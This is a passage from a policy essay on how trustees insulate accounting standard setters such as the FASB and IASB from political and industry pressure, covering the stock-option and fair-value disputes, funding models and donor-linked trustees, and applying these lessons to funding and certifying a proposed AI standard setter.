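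In *Remarks by Chairman Arthur Levitt*, a speech given on 6 June, Levitt (1996) complained that the trustees had largely stayed silent in public while critics attacked the FASB. He blamed a formula that allocated trustee seats mainly to the groups most affected by the standards. This criticism is serious because trustees who can't overrule a legislature can still support a board publicly, but those drawn from the board's critics have a reason not to.

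Some members of Congress saw the changes as a takeover by the SEC. Representative Christopher Cox (1996) objected that no statute gave the SEC the power to approve trustees. Senator Phil Gramm (1996), who chaired the Senate's securities subcommittee, urged the trustees to reject the changes. He thought filling as many as half the seats with "so-called 'public' representatives" would politicise the foundation and turn it into a front for government standard setting.

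The two sides settled on 8 July, and the Financial Accounting Foundation announced the terms in *FAF and SEC Reach Agreement on Changes in Composition of Accounting Foundation* (1996). The AICPA and the Financial Executives Institute each gave up a seat. The trustees created two new at-large seats and filled two vacant ones, choosing the new trustees in consultation with the SEC. The first three were the head of a large pension fund, a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve and a former chairman of the SEC.

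Levitt didn't win a formal right to approve trustees. The Los Angeles Times' *FASB Panel Agrees to More Public Members* (1996) reported that public members would have half the seats, but outside organisations kept the right to nominate a majority. Paul Miller's *Viewing the 1996 FAF restructuring as policy making* (2002) nevertheless concludes that Levitt prevailed. Miller also notes that the parties resolved the dispute without formal due process. The FASB had to consult the public before changing how companies counted stock options, but the SEC and the trustees could change who oversaw the FASB through letters and meetings.

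Both sides claimed to be protecting the FASB's independence, the trustees from the SEC and Levitt from the companies that followed its standards, and both concerns were reasonable. Because the FASB had trustees, Levitt could try to reduce the companies' influence without dismissing a board member or changing a standard. But he relied mainly on the threat to reconsider the FASB's official recognition. An SEC chairman who wanted weaker standards could have made the same threat to get more sympathetic trustees.

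The SEC did gain more influence a decade later. In 2006 it refused to approve the FASB's budget until the foundation agreed to let it propose, review and interview candidates for the board. The following March, the foundation agreed to give the SEC at least 30 days' notice before nominating trustees or board members. Cox, who had objected to Levitt's demands in 1996, was by then the SEC's chairman. In *Is the SEC a Threat to FASB's Independence* (2007), the former FASB chairman Edmund Jenkins worried that the new procedure would also let Congress, which oversees the SEC, get more directly involved.

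Levitt didn't think the 1996 settlement had solved the problem. After he left office, he wrote that the accounting boards had "fallen captive to constituent groups", according to Accounting Today's *SEC and Levitt ruffle FASB, GASB over appointments, structure*. The trustees' chair replied that the FASB's achievements showed it was independent enough to resist special interests. *FASB Council Doesn't Take Kindly to Levitt's Call*, also in Accounting Today, reports that Levitt now wanted the SEC to name all 16 trustees. That would have removed the industry's influence over the trustees, but also most of their independence from the SEC.

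### The second attempt at stock options

The FASB returned to stock options after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. In April 2003 it voted unanimously that companies should treat the cost of stock options as an expense, according to Accounting Today's *FASB Votes to Expense Stock Options* (2003). Opponents again went to Congress. NCEO's *House Votes to Block Options Expensing* (2004) reports that the House of Representatives voted 312 to 111 on 20 July 2004 to pass a bill limiting the change.

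The House intervened in the details of the accounting much more than the Senate had in 1994. Companies would have had to deduct the cost only of options granted to their five highest-ranking executives. They would also have had to estimate that cost using a volatility, a measure of how much a share price moves, of zero, which would have greatly reduced it. For example, the standard Black-Scholes formula values a five-year option to buy a $100 share for $100 at about $48 if volatility is 50 per cent a year, and at about $18 if it is zero. Both figures assume an interest rate of 4 per cent and no dividends.

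The bill, the *Stock Option Accounting Reform Act*, again bypassed the trustees. It would have barred the SEC from recognising any standard on deducting the cost of options unless the standard met the bill's requirements. The SEC would also have had to wait for a study of the economic impact.

This time trustees did mount a public defence, although they were those of the international foundation. Their chairman, Paul Volcker, a former head of the Federal Reserve, warned Congress in writing that accounting standards would lose consistency and credibility if politicians overrode professional standard setters. Accounting Today's *Accounting Rulemakers Get Support from Senate* (2004) reports that two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced a resolution supporting the FASB. The House bill never became law.

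In October 2004 the FASB delayed its stock option standard by six months, so that it would apply to periods beginning after 15 June 2005 instead of 15 December 2004. *FASB Delays Stock Option Rule* (2004) attributed the delay to pressure from companies and industry. But when the FASB issued the standard in December, it kept the requirement that it had given up ten years earlier. Accounting Today's *FASB stock comp rule ends decade-old debate* predicted that opponents would keep fighting the standard.

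The trustees had much the same powers as before, so the structure alone can't explain why the outcome changed. Several other things had changed by 2004.

| | 1994 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| SEC | Its chairman advised the FASB to retreat | It supported the FASB throughout |
| Congress | The Senate opposed the change by 88 to 9 | The House voted to limit it, but some senators organised in its defence |
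| Companies | Most opposed deducting the cost | A growing number already deducted it |
| International standards | The FASB acted without a matching international project | The IASB was working on a similar standard |
| Trustees | Mostly executives from business and accounting firms | More members from public life |
| Votes needed on the FASB | Five of seven | Four of seven |

The most important difference was probably the SEC's position. In 1994 the SEC, the agency the FASB most depended on, told it to give way, but in 2004 it gave "unwavering support", in the words of the SEC Historical Society. The accounting scandals had also made politicians less willing to be seen helping companies report higher profits. They may have made the SEC firmer too, though it's hard to say by how much.

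The lower voting threshold probably mattered less, because the FASB's 2003 decision was unanimous. The additional public trustees may have helped choose more determined board members, but their effect is hard to separate from other factors. Levitt later criticized the trustees, which is another reason to doubt that his 1996 reform deserves much of the credit.

### European pressure in October 2008

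During the 2008 financial crisis, politicians turned to a different accounting question, the value of bank assets that few people wanted to buy. The FASB's 1995 standard defines fair value as what willing parties would pay for an asset now, "other than in a forced or liquidation sale". Banks that held bonds for trading had to record them at fair value and deduct any fall from their profits. Many bankers argued that market prices had fallen far below what the bonds would eventually pay. Investors had reason to suspect that banks didn't want to report their losses.

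American rules let banks move such assets out of the trading category in rare circumstances, while the IASB's rules did not. On 7 October 2008 the European Union's finance ministers demanded the same treatment for European banks and wanted the matter settled by the end of the month. The EU had strong leverage because the IASB's standards bind European companies only after the EU adopts them. If the IASB refused, the European Commission could move to change the rule in the EU's version of the standard.

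The international trustees let the IASB skip its normal consultation. The IASB issued the change on 13 October, six days after the ministers' statement, with two members dissenting. The Commission wrote it into EU law two days later.

The change also let banks use hindsight, because until the end of October they could backdate the move to 1 July. If a bond was worth €100 on 1 July and €85 on 30 September, a bank could move it to the new category at €100 and leave the €15 fall out of its third-quarter profit, unless it judged that the borrower was likely to miss payments.

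In *Reclassification of Financial Assets under IAS 39* (2011), Peter Fiechter studied how 219 European banks used the rule change. About a third of them reclassified assets, which let them avoid substantial losses and report significantly higher profits and regulatory capital. Deutsche Bank reported a pre-tax profit of €93 million for the third quarter of 2008 and put its benefit from the change at €845 million. Under the old rule, it would have reported a loss of about €750 million.

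Of these episodes, the one in 2008 most weakens the case for trustees. The American trustees had no formal power over the opponents' threat in 1994, whereas the international trustees in 2008 had to decide whether an important protection would apply, and they removed it. A consultation of even a few weeks would have let investors object to the backdating.

The trustees had serious reasons for agreeing. The EU was the IASB's most important group of users, and a separate European version of the rule could have led other governments to write their own. The change also brought the IASB closer to American practice. If the trustees had refused, European banks might have got their relief anyway, and the IASB might have lost much of its authority. But if this reasoning is right, the trustees couldn't protect the IASB from a government whose recognition it needed.

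The foundation now has a rule against skipping consultation, which makes a repeat of 2008 harder. The Monitoring Board is a less certain protection, because it gave the European Commission, a leading source of the 2008 pressure, a veto over future trustees.

### Congress and fair value in 2009

American banks also wanted relief. At a House subcommittee hearing on 12 March 2009, members demanded that the FASB change its guidance on fair value, and the subcommittee's chairman, Paul Kanjorski, pressed for action within three weeks. The FASB's chairman, Robert Herz, later wrote that it seemed clear to him from the outset that the discussion would not be neutral. According to the SEC Historical Society, a bill introduced in the House that year would have created a federal board to approve and oversee accounting standards.

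The FASB published proposals within a week of the hearing and allowed about two weeks for comments. On 2 April, three weeks after the hearing, it approved two changes. One gave companies more guidance for deciding when a low price came from a forced sale, which made it easier for them to rely on their own estimates. The other applied to bonds that had lost value but that a bank didn't intend to sell and was unlikely to have to. The bank would now deduct from its profits only the part of the loss that came from the borrower's expected failure to pay.

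The second change passed by three votes to two. The trustees had no vote on it, but their decision in 2008 to cut the board to five members had made such a result possible. The change would have failed under the four-vote rule that the finance executives had wanted in 1995. They wanted that rule to make new standards harder to issue, but in 2009 it would have protected an existing standard that banks disliked.

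The SEC's role was also less clear-cut than in 2004. In December 2008 it had advised Congress against suspending fair-value accounting but recommended better guidance for inactive markets. So at least part of what the FASB did had a reasonable technical basis. The hearing clearly determined how fast the FASB acted, but it's less clear how much the content of its changes would have differed if the board had taken a year.

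The FASB kept its institutional independence. The bill for a new federal board failed, the SEC Historical Society reports. Later proposals would have given a new council of financial regulators a role in reviewing accounting standards. In a joint letter, the Center for Audit Quality (2009), which represents audit firms, and other groups urged Congress not to place oversight of the FASB within the regulation of systemic financial risk. The Center defended the board's independence even though the largest audit firms had opposed the FASB's proposal on stock options in 1994. Groups that dislike a particular standard may still prefer a private board to the alternatives. Their support can help the board survive, but it doesn't protect every standard the board writes.

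### What trustees and agencies contributed

These episodes give little support to the claim that trustees alone can stop political interference. In the disputes over stock options and fair value, the pressure came mainly through the legal recognition of the standards, which trustees don't control.

A defender of trustees could reply that politicians used these cruder methods because trustees blocked the easier ones. Threatening legislation takes time and attracts attention, and the 2004 bill failed even though a large majority of the House voted for it. No government replaced the members of the FASB or the IASB to get its way in these disputes, whereas in 2026 the SEC replaced most of the PCAOB in a single announcement. The comparison is only suggestive, because the SEC appoints the PCAOB's members directly.

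The stock-option case fits this more modest defence quite well. The FASB lost in 1994, but it survived and kept its opinion, and later members could return to the question when politics had changed. In the meantime, investors could find the cost of options in the notes to the accounts. But ten years is a long time to wait for a standard, and the FASB might never have succeeded without the scandals.

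Trustees backed by a strong agency did better in 2004, but the agency's strength was not enough. The SEC also had ample legal power in 1994, when its chairman, Levitt, used his influence to encourage the FASB to retreat. He later called this the biggest mistake of his time in office. Two years after the retreat, he used the SEC's power to reduce industry's influence over the trustees. The SEC could protect the FASB, weaken it or reform its overseers, depending on who led the agency and what they wanted.

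The international trustees had no agency like the SEC to back them in 2008, which may partly explain why they gave way so fast. A single case can't establish that, though. The crisis was severe, and the SEC didn't prevent the FASB from moving almost as fast the following spring.

There are also too few episodes to separate the effects of trustees from other influences. Several conditions changed at once between 1994 and 2004, and the two fair-value changes took place in the same crisis. All these boards had trustees, so there is no comparison with similar boards without them. Famous disputes are also a biased sample, because a list of public battles would miss any threat that trustees privately persuaded a senator to drop and any project that the FASB abandoned to avoid a fight. Even Zeff's 35 instances are all cases in which someone applied pressure, so they can't be used to estimate how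 often trustees deterred it.

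## Whether industry influence arrives through money and careers

A company that helps fund a standard setter, or used to employ some of the people who run it, may be able to influence it without complaining to politicians. Trustees should make such influence harder, since they collect the money and choose the board, but how well they can do this depends a good deal on where the money comes from.

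### Four ways to pay a standard setter

| Source of money | What it prevents | Who still has leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Donations collected by trustees | Board members having to ask companies for money themselves | Any donor large enough to be missed |
| Compulsory levy | Companies withholding money over a standard they dislike | The agency or legislature that sets or approves the levy |
| Member fees | Members using the body's work without paying | Large members, especially if they can resign |
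| Endowed trust | The founder taking its money back | Whoever decides whether to refill the trust |

The IFRS Foundation relies on donations and on income from licences and publications. In the United States, a levy called the accounting support fee pays for most of the PCAOB's work and helps fund the FASB. Self-regulatory bodies usually charge their members. Meta uses a trust to fund its Oversight Board, which rules on what may stay on the company's platforms.

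### Who pays for the international standards

The IFRS Foundation had an income of £66.1 million in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Contributions made up 60 per cent of it and earned revenue the other 40 per cent. All the contributions were voluntary, including those from governments. The foundation keeps the money for its two boards separate.

| Source | IASB (accounting) | ISSB (sustainability) |
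|---|---|---|
| National contributions, including start-up money for the ISSB | £13.5m (48%) | £14.3m (38%) |
| Philanthropies | £0.04m (under 1%) | £6.6m (17%) |
| Companies and others | £2.6m (9%) | £2.5m (7%) |
| Licences, publications and other earned revenue | £12.2m (43%) | £14.4m (38%) |
| Total | £28.3m | £37.8m |

These categories make industry's share look more clear-cut than it is, because businesses in several countries pay through a national scheme. Deutsche Bank, BASF and Siemens, for example, pay through Germany's accounting standards committee.

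The audit networks Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC each gave the foundation $865,652 through their international firms. Their German, Canadian and South Korean firms each gave at least £100,000 more, although the Korean payments covered two years. Together the four networks gave at least £3.9 million, about 6 per cent of the foundation's income. They also pay annual licence fees, so some of the foundation's earned revenue comes from its donors.

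Losing 6 per cent of its income would hurt the foundation but would not close it. In its own stress tests, it could still pay its bills for 18 months if every contribution without a contract fell to zero. It would run out of money by June 2027 only if its income fell by about 57 per cent and it made no cuts in spending. It also has reserves of £49 million, enough for about nine months. A donor who left over a draft standard could therefore embarrass the trustees but could not bankrupt the foundation.

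A gradual funding shortage has had a larger effect. In October 2025 the IFRS Foundation said that just over a quarter of the jurisdictions that require its accounting standards help pay for the IASB. Some had reduced or ended their contributions, and inflation had lowered the value of the rest. The trustees cut 76 jobs and decided to shrink both boards. No donor needed to ask for these cuts, and the IASB's chair says the board still kept to its work plan. But a smaller staff can take on fewer projects, which benefits companies that want fewer new rules, whether or not they helped cause the shortage.

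Bloomberg Government's *Global Accounting, ESG Body Cuts Costs, Seeks Funding* (2026) reported that the foundation accepts it needs a new funding model. The trustees want each jurisdiction that uses the standards to pay a fair share. This would make the foundation less dependent on large donors, but it would still depend on governments choosing to pay.

Some of those governments already have other powers over the foundation. The European Commission gave £2.6 million in 2025 and China's finance ministry gave more than £1 million. Both have seats on the Monitoring Board, so they help decide who may become a trustee. The EU can also refuse to adopt a standard, and that power was enough to make the trustees give way in 2008.

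### A funding condition from the SEC's chairman

An official can use a standard setter's funding to influence it without contributing any money. Since 2007, foreign companies listed in the United States have been able to report under international standards without reconciling their accounts to US standards. When the SEC made this change, it noted the ability of the trustees' foundation to obtain "stable funding" for the IASB.

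Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, returned to that phrase in a speech in Paris on 10 September 2025, as Thomson Reuters reported. He warned that if the IASB didn't receive full and stable funding, the SEC might have to review its 2007 decision. Cooley's *SEC Chair Atkins Urges IFRS Foundation to Forego ISSB Support* reprints the passage. Atkins was concerned that the trustees also had to raise money for the ISSB, and he encouraged them to prioritize the IASB. He also said that nobody should use accounting standards to pursue "political or social agendas".

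Cooley's title goes further than the passage. Atkins asked the trustees to put the IASB first, but he didn't ask them to close the ISSB or name an accounting standard he wanted changed. He did, however, put pressure on the agenda by tying American acceptance of the IASB's standards to what its parent foundation spends money on and which subjects it takes up. As a member of the Monitoring Board, he also has a say in who becomes a trustee.

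The warning came while the SEC was already reconsidering which foreign companies should get special treatment. In *Remarks by Chair Atkins at the Investor Advisory Committee Meeting*, Atkins (2025) described a public consultation on the question but denied that the SEC wanted to discourage foreign companies from listing.

The IFRS Foundation's accounts partly support him. In 2025 the IASB ran a deficit of £1.4 million while the ISSB had a surplus of £2.5 million. But contributions to the IASB rose that year from £15.2 million to £16.1 million, and the size of its deficit depends partly on how the foundation divides shared costs, which it does mostly by headcount. The foundation also lets jurisdictions pay only for the board whose standards they use. Donors who support the ISSB might otherwise have given more to the IASB, but the accounts can't show that. The foundation's list of American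 donors for 2025 contains charities, companies and the AICPA, but no government agency.

The trustees discussed the SEC's views at their October 2025 meeting and have kept the ISSB. ESG Today's *IFRS Foundation Approves 5-Year Operating and Financing Plan for ISSB* reports that the foundation has since secured funding for the ISSB for 2027 to 2031. The trustees seem to have protected the ISSB from the SEC's pressure this time, although the SEC has not yet carried out its threat.

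### What a compulsory levy changes

A listed company that dislikes a standard can't refuse to pay the PCAOB's accounting support fee, but the SEC approves the fee every year. The SEC (2026) cut the fee for 2026 by 18.4 per cent, to $306.0 million. Listed companies will pay $280.3 million of this, and brokers and dealers will pay the rest. It also cut the PCAOB's total budget by 9.4 per cent, to $362.1 million, the chair's pay by 52 per cent and other members' pay by 42 per cent.

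Atkins said that the fee works like a tax and that the SEC must ensure the benefits to investors justify the burden on businesses. That is a legitimate reason to examine a budget. According to CFO Dive, some observers expected the cut to squeeze the PCAOB's enforcement work, and they could also be right. A levy can free a standard setter from the companies that pay it but still leave it short of money if the agency in charge agrees with those companies.

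The SEC also approves the FASB's support fee. CFO Dive reported that the SEC found the fee consistent with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act about two months after cutting the PCAOB's budget. The FASB's parent foundation bases its budget on planned projects and the boards' technical agendas. That is sensible, but it also shows an agency reviewing the budget what the agenda items cost. In 2006, the SEC refused to approve the FASB's budget until it gained a role in choosing board members, which shows that an agency can also use budget approval to gain influence over appointments.

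Trustees can prevent very little of this. They can argue for a larger budget and save some money for bad years, but they can't collect a levy that the SEC hasn't approved. A legislature could help by fixing the levy for several years at a time or by setting a minimum.

### Trustees who come from the donors

Money and careers are hard to separate at the IFRS Foundation because the same organisations often supply both. At the end of 2025, five of its 22 trustees held senior posts at organisations that had given it money that year:

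- Koushik Chatterjee was chief financial officer of Tata Steel, the only donor listed for India.
- Maria Theofilaktidis was chief auditor of the Bank of Nova Scotia.
- Sukjoon Lee was chief executive of South Korea's NongHyup Financial Group.
- Steven Maijoor was on the executive board of the Dutch central bank.
- Chong-Tee Ong chaired Singapore's accounting and corporate regulator.

Three others had each previously worked for a donor: Bank of America, BASF and China's finance ministry. A ninth was a director of the American banks of Morgan Stanley, which gave a small sum.

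Much of this has an innocent explanation, since a foundation that sets financial reporting standards will look for both trustees and money in the financial world, and two of the five organisations are public authorities. A post at a donor isn't evidence of influence, and Lee attended none of the three scheduled trustee meetings in 2025. But some trustees with these ties sat on important committees. Lee and the former Bank of America executive helped to oversee fundraising, and the former BASF executive, who joined in September, sat on the committee that recommends people for the IASB and the ISSB.

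None of these trustees could vote on an accounting standard, so any influence would have to come through the kind of person they chose for a board. That is difficult to detect from a list of names. A good test would compare board members' backgrounds with the standards they proposed, over enough years to separate one member's effect from another's. Even then, an association might not be evidence of influence, because trustees could choose a banker when they expected the board to work mainly on banks.

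People from donor organisations work more directly on the content of standards through the foundation's Interpretations Committee. Its 14 outside members answer questions about how to apply the accounting standards and can suggest that the IASB make narrow amendments. Three members whose terms ended in June 2025 came from Deutsche Bank, BDO and PwC, all of which are donors or belong to networks that are. The committee needs people who apply the standards every day, and the IASB limits the risk of industry influence by making the final decision on amendments itself.

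Outsiders can also write to the trustees about a project. In 2025 the trustees' Due Process Oversight Committee considered correspondence about the IASB's work on rate-regulated companies, whose prices a public authority controls. It concluded that the IASB had followed the required steps. The committee holds its oversight meetings in public, so this route is much safer than a private conversation between a trustee and a former colleague.

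Rules about careers can deal with some of these problems. The IASB requires full-time members to cut ties with their employers, which removes a direct link but not a member's habits of thought or hope of a good job later. Longer bans on working for the industry after leaving the board would help with the influence of future jobs, but would also make recruitment harder. The IFRS Foundation could more easily reduce the overlap among its trustees by barring current employees of donors from the committees that choose board members and raise money.

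### Paying for an AI standard setter

Frontier AI would make both kinds of dependence worse. Employing 100 engineers at Thomas's estimate of $1 million each would cost a standard setter $100 million a year, more than the £64.8 million (roughly $86 million) that the IFRS Foundation spent in total in 2025. There are also far fewer companies to share the cost. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paid equally for their planned Standards Authority and one of them left, it would lose a third of its income. No audit firm has nearly that much financial leverage over the IFRS Foundation.

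Thomas would avoid member fees by charging companies that provide computing power. These companies would pass the cost on to their customers, including people who use American machines to run foreign models or open-weight models, which anyone can download. Because so many customers would share the cost, no single developer could threaten to stop paying.

The levy would be less neutral if the largest providers were also frontier developers. Google both builds models and sells computing power. It would have no right to withhold the money, so it couldn't use the levy to bargain over a particular rule, but it would have a strong interest in keeping the levy low. Thomas also doesn't explain how the levy would apply to computing in a developer's own data centres. If that were exempt, the largest developers could pay less than their smaller rivals, who have to rent computing power.

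His standard setter would write its own budget, and the supervising agency would approve it. To stop the agency from underfunding the body, the statute would set a minimum and a maximum for the levy as percentages of spending on computing. If taxable spending were $200 billion a year and the limits were 0.05 and 0.1 per cent, the levy would have to raise between $100 million and $200 million. An agency that disliked the standard setter could not abolish its funding but could cut it by as much as half, so it could easily make a cut the size of the PCAOB's. Narrower limits would give more protection but make a wasteful body harder to discipline.

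In their Council on Foreign Relations piece, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy propose a stricter rule, that only non-industry money should pay for the definitions. They compare a body funded by the companies it evaluates with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid for their own ratings. Read literally, their rule would exclude Thomas's levy, because AI companies would supply much of the money. But the analogy is a weaker objection to a levy than to a donation or a fee for service, because a bond issuer could take its business to another agency, whereas a computing provider would have to pay the levy regardless of what the standard setter decided.

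The three authors suggest that the industry could pay for shared testing tools through an engineering body such as MLCommons, which could make them available to every evaluator. Companies might still have some influence on the standards this way. If they pay for good tests of cyberattacks and nobody pays for tests of manipulation, specification writers will find it easier to set a precise limit for cyberattacks.

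Money from outside industry can also influence a standard setter. Philanthropies supplied 17 per cent of the ISSB's income in 2025, and the foundation says that many of the grants it receives run for several years, support specific projects and depend on it meeting agreed conditions. An AI standard setter with a large grant for biological risks might unintentionally neglect other dangers. Grants that the board could spend on any project would reduce this problem, though donors could still decline to renew them.

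#### Money that nobody can take back

An endowment does the most to remove the threat that a funder will withdraw its money. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (2026), Yoshino and Lemos, who sit on Meta's Oversight Board, recommend irrevocable funding for independent bodies that oversee AI companies. They argue that a company must not be able to punish a decision by taking back money or penalising the people who made it, so members should also have fixed, staggered terms and lose their seats only for cause.

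Money is only one condition on their list. They also want the body's decisions to bind the company. The Oversight Board has issued more than 200 decisions, and Meta must obey its orders to restore or remove posts. The Board has also made more than 300 recommendations, which Meta may reject. By the Board's own count, Meta has adopted about three-quarters of them in whole or in part. A well-funded AI standard setter without binding authority would be in a similar position, because developers could ignore its recommendation to adopt an expensive safeguard.

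A permanent endowment for frontier AI would also be very large. If the money earned 4 per cent a year after inflation, the trust would need $2.5 billion to spend $100 million a year indefinitely. A trust lasting only ten years would need about $811 million, but its founders would regain their leverage as the money ran down. By the ninth year, members who wanted the body to survive might avoid a confrontation they would have welcomed earlier.

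Outsiders would also need to know the terms of the trust. Yoshino and Lemos complain that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints a majority of the company's directors, doesn't publish its governing agreement. Its trustees serve one-year terms, and shareholders have little-understood powers to override them. An endowment that funded a standard setter under secret terms would raise the same doubts about who could change them.

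### Who pays the certifiers

Letting developers choose who checks them could undo the work of even a perfectly funded standard setter. *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, published by AI Frontiers and the Institute for Law & AI, makes this argument against proposals for independent verification organisations, private bodies that a government would license to certify developers. Developers would typically select and pay these bodies.

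Legislators have taken up the idea. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, who would also report to federal overseers. Connecticut has created a pilot scheme with up to five verifiers, whose approval would help a company in court. A failed California bill would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met an accredited private organisation's standards.

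Supporters, including the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the policy writer Dean Ball, reply that verifiers would understand the technology better than officials do and that competition would keep their methods current. Competition may well make verifiers quicker and better informed. But their customers are developers, and a developer whose launch is at stake has a reason to prefer a verifier that rarely rejects a system. Strict verifiers would lose business, which would push them toward leniency even if nobody offered a bribe. In versions where the verifier also sets the technical standard, the developer would be choosing its own standard.

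Accounting has not fully solved this problem. The support fee funds the PCAOB to write audit standards and inspect audit firms, but listed companies still pay their own auditors. Under the White House accord, developers also hire their own auditors. A standard setter could remove this financial tie by assigning an auditor to each developer and paying for the audit from a levy. Developers could then no longer pick a lenient firm, but the standard setter would gain power over auditors' incomes, and someone else would have to oversee its use of that power.

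The essay's remedy is compulsory liability insurance. An insurer that underestimated a developer's risks would have to pay for the resulting harm, so it would have a reason to inspect carefully and charge unsafe developers more. This deals with the conflict of interest even if the developer chooses the insurer, because a lenient insurer risks its own money.

The case for insurance is weaker for the worst harms. An insurer whose payout is capped at $1 billion loses the same amount whether an accident does $1 billion or $50 billion of damage, so it has no financial reason to ask for safeguards that would only reduce damage above $1 billion.

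## Who answers when a standard fails

A standard can fail even when its writers are well paid and nobody has pressured them. Critics of trustees think it then becomes unclear which layer of the organization is responsible. One way to test this is to ask, for past failures and disputes, who had to explain the decision, to whom, who could order a change and who bore a consequence. Three of these questions come from Bovens's definition of accountability. The question of who could order a change is added because explaining a bad standard doesn't fix it.

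### Bad loans before 2008

Before the financial crisis, American and international accounting standards both used an "incurred loss" rule for loans. A bank could record a loss only once there was evidence, such as missed payments, that it had probably already happened. A bank that expected unemployment to rise and borrowers to default next year could not yet record those losses.

Suppose a bank makes 1,000 five-year loans and expects 20 of them to default, four in the first year, losing $50,000 on each. Under the old rule, it would record no loss on the day it made the loans. Under the rule that the FASB later adopted, it records the whole $1 million immediately. Under the IASB's new rule, it starts with the $200,000 from first-year defaults, and moves to the full expected loss on any loan whose risk has risen significantly. (These figures ignore interest.)

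Banks entered the crisis with small reserves and had to record heavy losses when they could least afford them. Bank supervisors blamed the rule, and so indirectly the two boards responsible for it. The boards' reason for the rule was that banks allowed to record losses they merely expect can set aside too much in good years and use the surplus to hide bad ones. The SEC, the agency with the most power over the American standard, shared this worry and had itself pushed banks towards smaller reserves. In 1998 the American bank SunTrust reduced its past loan-loss charges by $100 million after the SEC questioned them.

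The request to replace the rule came from the leaders of the G20 countries, who met in London on 2 April 2009 and called for better recognition of loan losses by the end of that year. Nobody with legal power over the boards ordered the change. Both boards missed the deadline by years.

| | IASB | FASB |
|---|---|---|
| First proposal | November 2009 | May 2010 |
| Final standard | July 2014 | June 2016 |
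| Start of use | January 2018 | 2020 for larger listed companies, 2023 for most others |
| Time from the G20's request to use | Nearly 9 years | Nearly 11 years, or nearly 14 |

Banks needed part of this time to prepare. EY (2017) surveyed 29 major banks on their readiness the year before the international rule took effect. Canada's bank supervisor, OSFI, had long supported the change, and the country's largest banks were due to start two months early, in November 2017. In the United States, Congress let banks postpone the new rule again when the pandemic began in 2020.

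The boards also spent years trying to agree on a single model and failed. The delay came from having two standard setters side by side and had little to do with trustees. A direct chain of command might not have been faster, since the PCAOB, which has no trustees, left some temporary audit standards in place for two decades.

Political pressure probably mattered too. On the day of the G20's request, the FASB approved the fair-value changes that members of Congress had demanded three weeks earlier. Those changes were much simpler than the loan-loss standard, which explains some of the difference in speed. But they also let banks report smaller losses, while the loan-loss standard would make banks report losses sooner.

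The boards' leaders had to explain the old rule to legislators and bank supervisors. The SEC could have written a replacement for American companies, and the EU could have changed its own version of the international standard, but neither did. Bank shareholders and taxpayers bore much of the cost of the crisis, though the accounting rule was only one of many causes. Neither group of trustees appears to have dismissed a board member over the rule.

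This supports the critics only in part, because it was easy to find out who had written the rule and, in the United States, who could have replaced it. But the SEC had no duty to act by a particular date or to explain why it hadn't acted.

### The dispute over private companies

Trustees bear more responsibility when they decide how standard setting is organised. In the United States, the Journal of Accountancy reported critics' complaints that the FASB wrote its standards mainly for investors in about 15,000 listed companies, while more than 28 million private companies had different needs. Many of those private companies had to produce financial statements under the same standards.

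In late 2009 the Financial Accounting Foundation, the AICPA and the association of state accountancy boards set up a panel on accounting standards for private companies. In January 2011 a large majority of its members recommended a separate board for these companies. According to the foundation's *Blue-Ribbon Panel Addressing Standards for Private Companies Submits Report of Recommendations*, the foundation's trustees would oversee the board, but the board would make its own exceptions to American accounting principles.

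The trustees rejected this. In October 2011 they proposed a council of 11 to 15 members, chaired by an FASB member, according to Accounting Today. Two-thirds of the council would have to approve an exception, and the FASB would then have to ratify it. IAS Plus' *AICPA disappointed about FAF decision not to create an independent standard setter* (2011) reports that the AICPA said it was "profoundly disappointed". Its head, Barry Melancon, objected most to the FASB's veto.

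In CFO's *FASB as Private Company Standards Setter* (2011), Polley, the foundation's president, gave the trustees' main reason against a second board with full authority. She said it "will result in two GAAPs", meaning two sets of generally accepted accounting principles. A lender comparing a private company with a listed one would then have to translate between the two sets.

The trustees approved the Private Company Council in May 2012, after public comment. The final plan no longer required an FASB member to chair the council. The FASB would also "endorse" the council's decisions instead of "ratifying" them, according to FM magazine's *US gets new council for private company financial reporting standards* (2012). The FASB could still refuse to endorse a decision. Decisions also had to go out for public comment before becoming part of the standards, according to Accounting Today's *New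 Private Company Standards Council Established*.

The trustees were clearly responsible in this case. They published a proposal, heard objections, gave a reason and voted. But those who disagreed had no obvious way to make them reconsider. The SEC is mainly concerned with listed companies, and the AICPA no longer controlled the trustees' seats. In 2013 the AICPA published its own optional framework for small and medium-sized businesses, in effect partly leaving the system.

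It is harder to say whether the trustees stayed out of the content of the standards. They didn't decide how a private company should account for a lease or an acquisition. But a board free of the FASB's veto would very likely have allowed more exceptions, and the trustees' stated reason for the veto was to keep the standards from diverging. They were choosing roughly how much private companies' accounts should differ from public companies', even if they left the details to others.

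Trustees can't avoid every decision that affects the content of standards, because somebody has to decide which boards exist. For example, the foundation behind an AI standard setter might have to decide whether small developers get their own board. It would be more honest for its charter to say that such decisions affect content, and to require trustees to publish their reasons, than to state that trustees have no influence on content.

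### Who decides what government accounts should cover

The American trustees were more closely involved with a specific standard in 2013. They also oversee the Governmental Accounting Standards Board (GASB), which writes accounting standards for state and local governments. The GASB was working on a plan for governments to publish five-year projections of their cash flows and financial obligations. Associations representing governors' budget officers, cities, counties and government finance officers objected, and several said the plan was outside the GASB's jurisdiction.

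In February 2013 the trustees proposed to decide for themselves which projects were within that jurisdiction. Governing's *The Trouble with GASB* reported that the projections could then go ahead only if the trustees found them in scope. Richard Tracy, a former auditor of Portland, Oregon, thought the trustees were responding to "special interests". The foundation denied that any particular project had prompted its proposal and pointed to a study it had commissioned in May 2011, which found no consensus on how far the GASB's authority extended.

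The trustees did have a case, because a board that can define its own powers can keep expanding them. According to Gauthier, in *FAF issues revised proposal on GASB oversight*, the GASB alone had until then decided whether a subject was within its authority, and some critics saw that as a conflict of interest. But Amanda Noble, a member of the GASB's advisory council, noted that the trustees acknowledged in their proposal that there was no clear line between subjects inside and outside that authority. Someone would still have to use judgement, and under the proposal that would be the trustees instead of the GASB.

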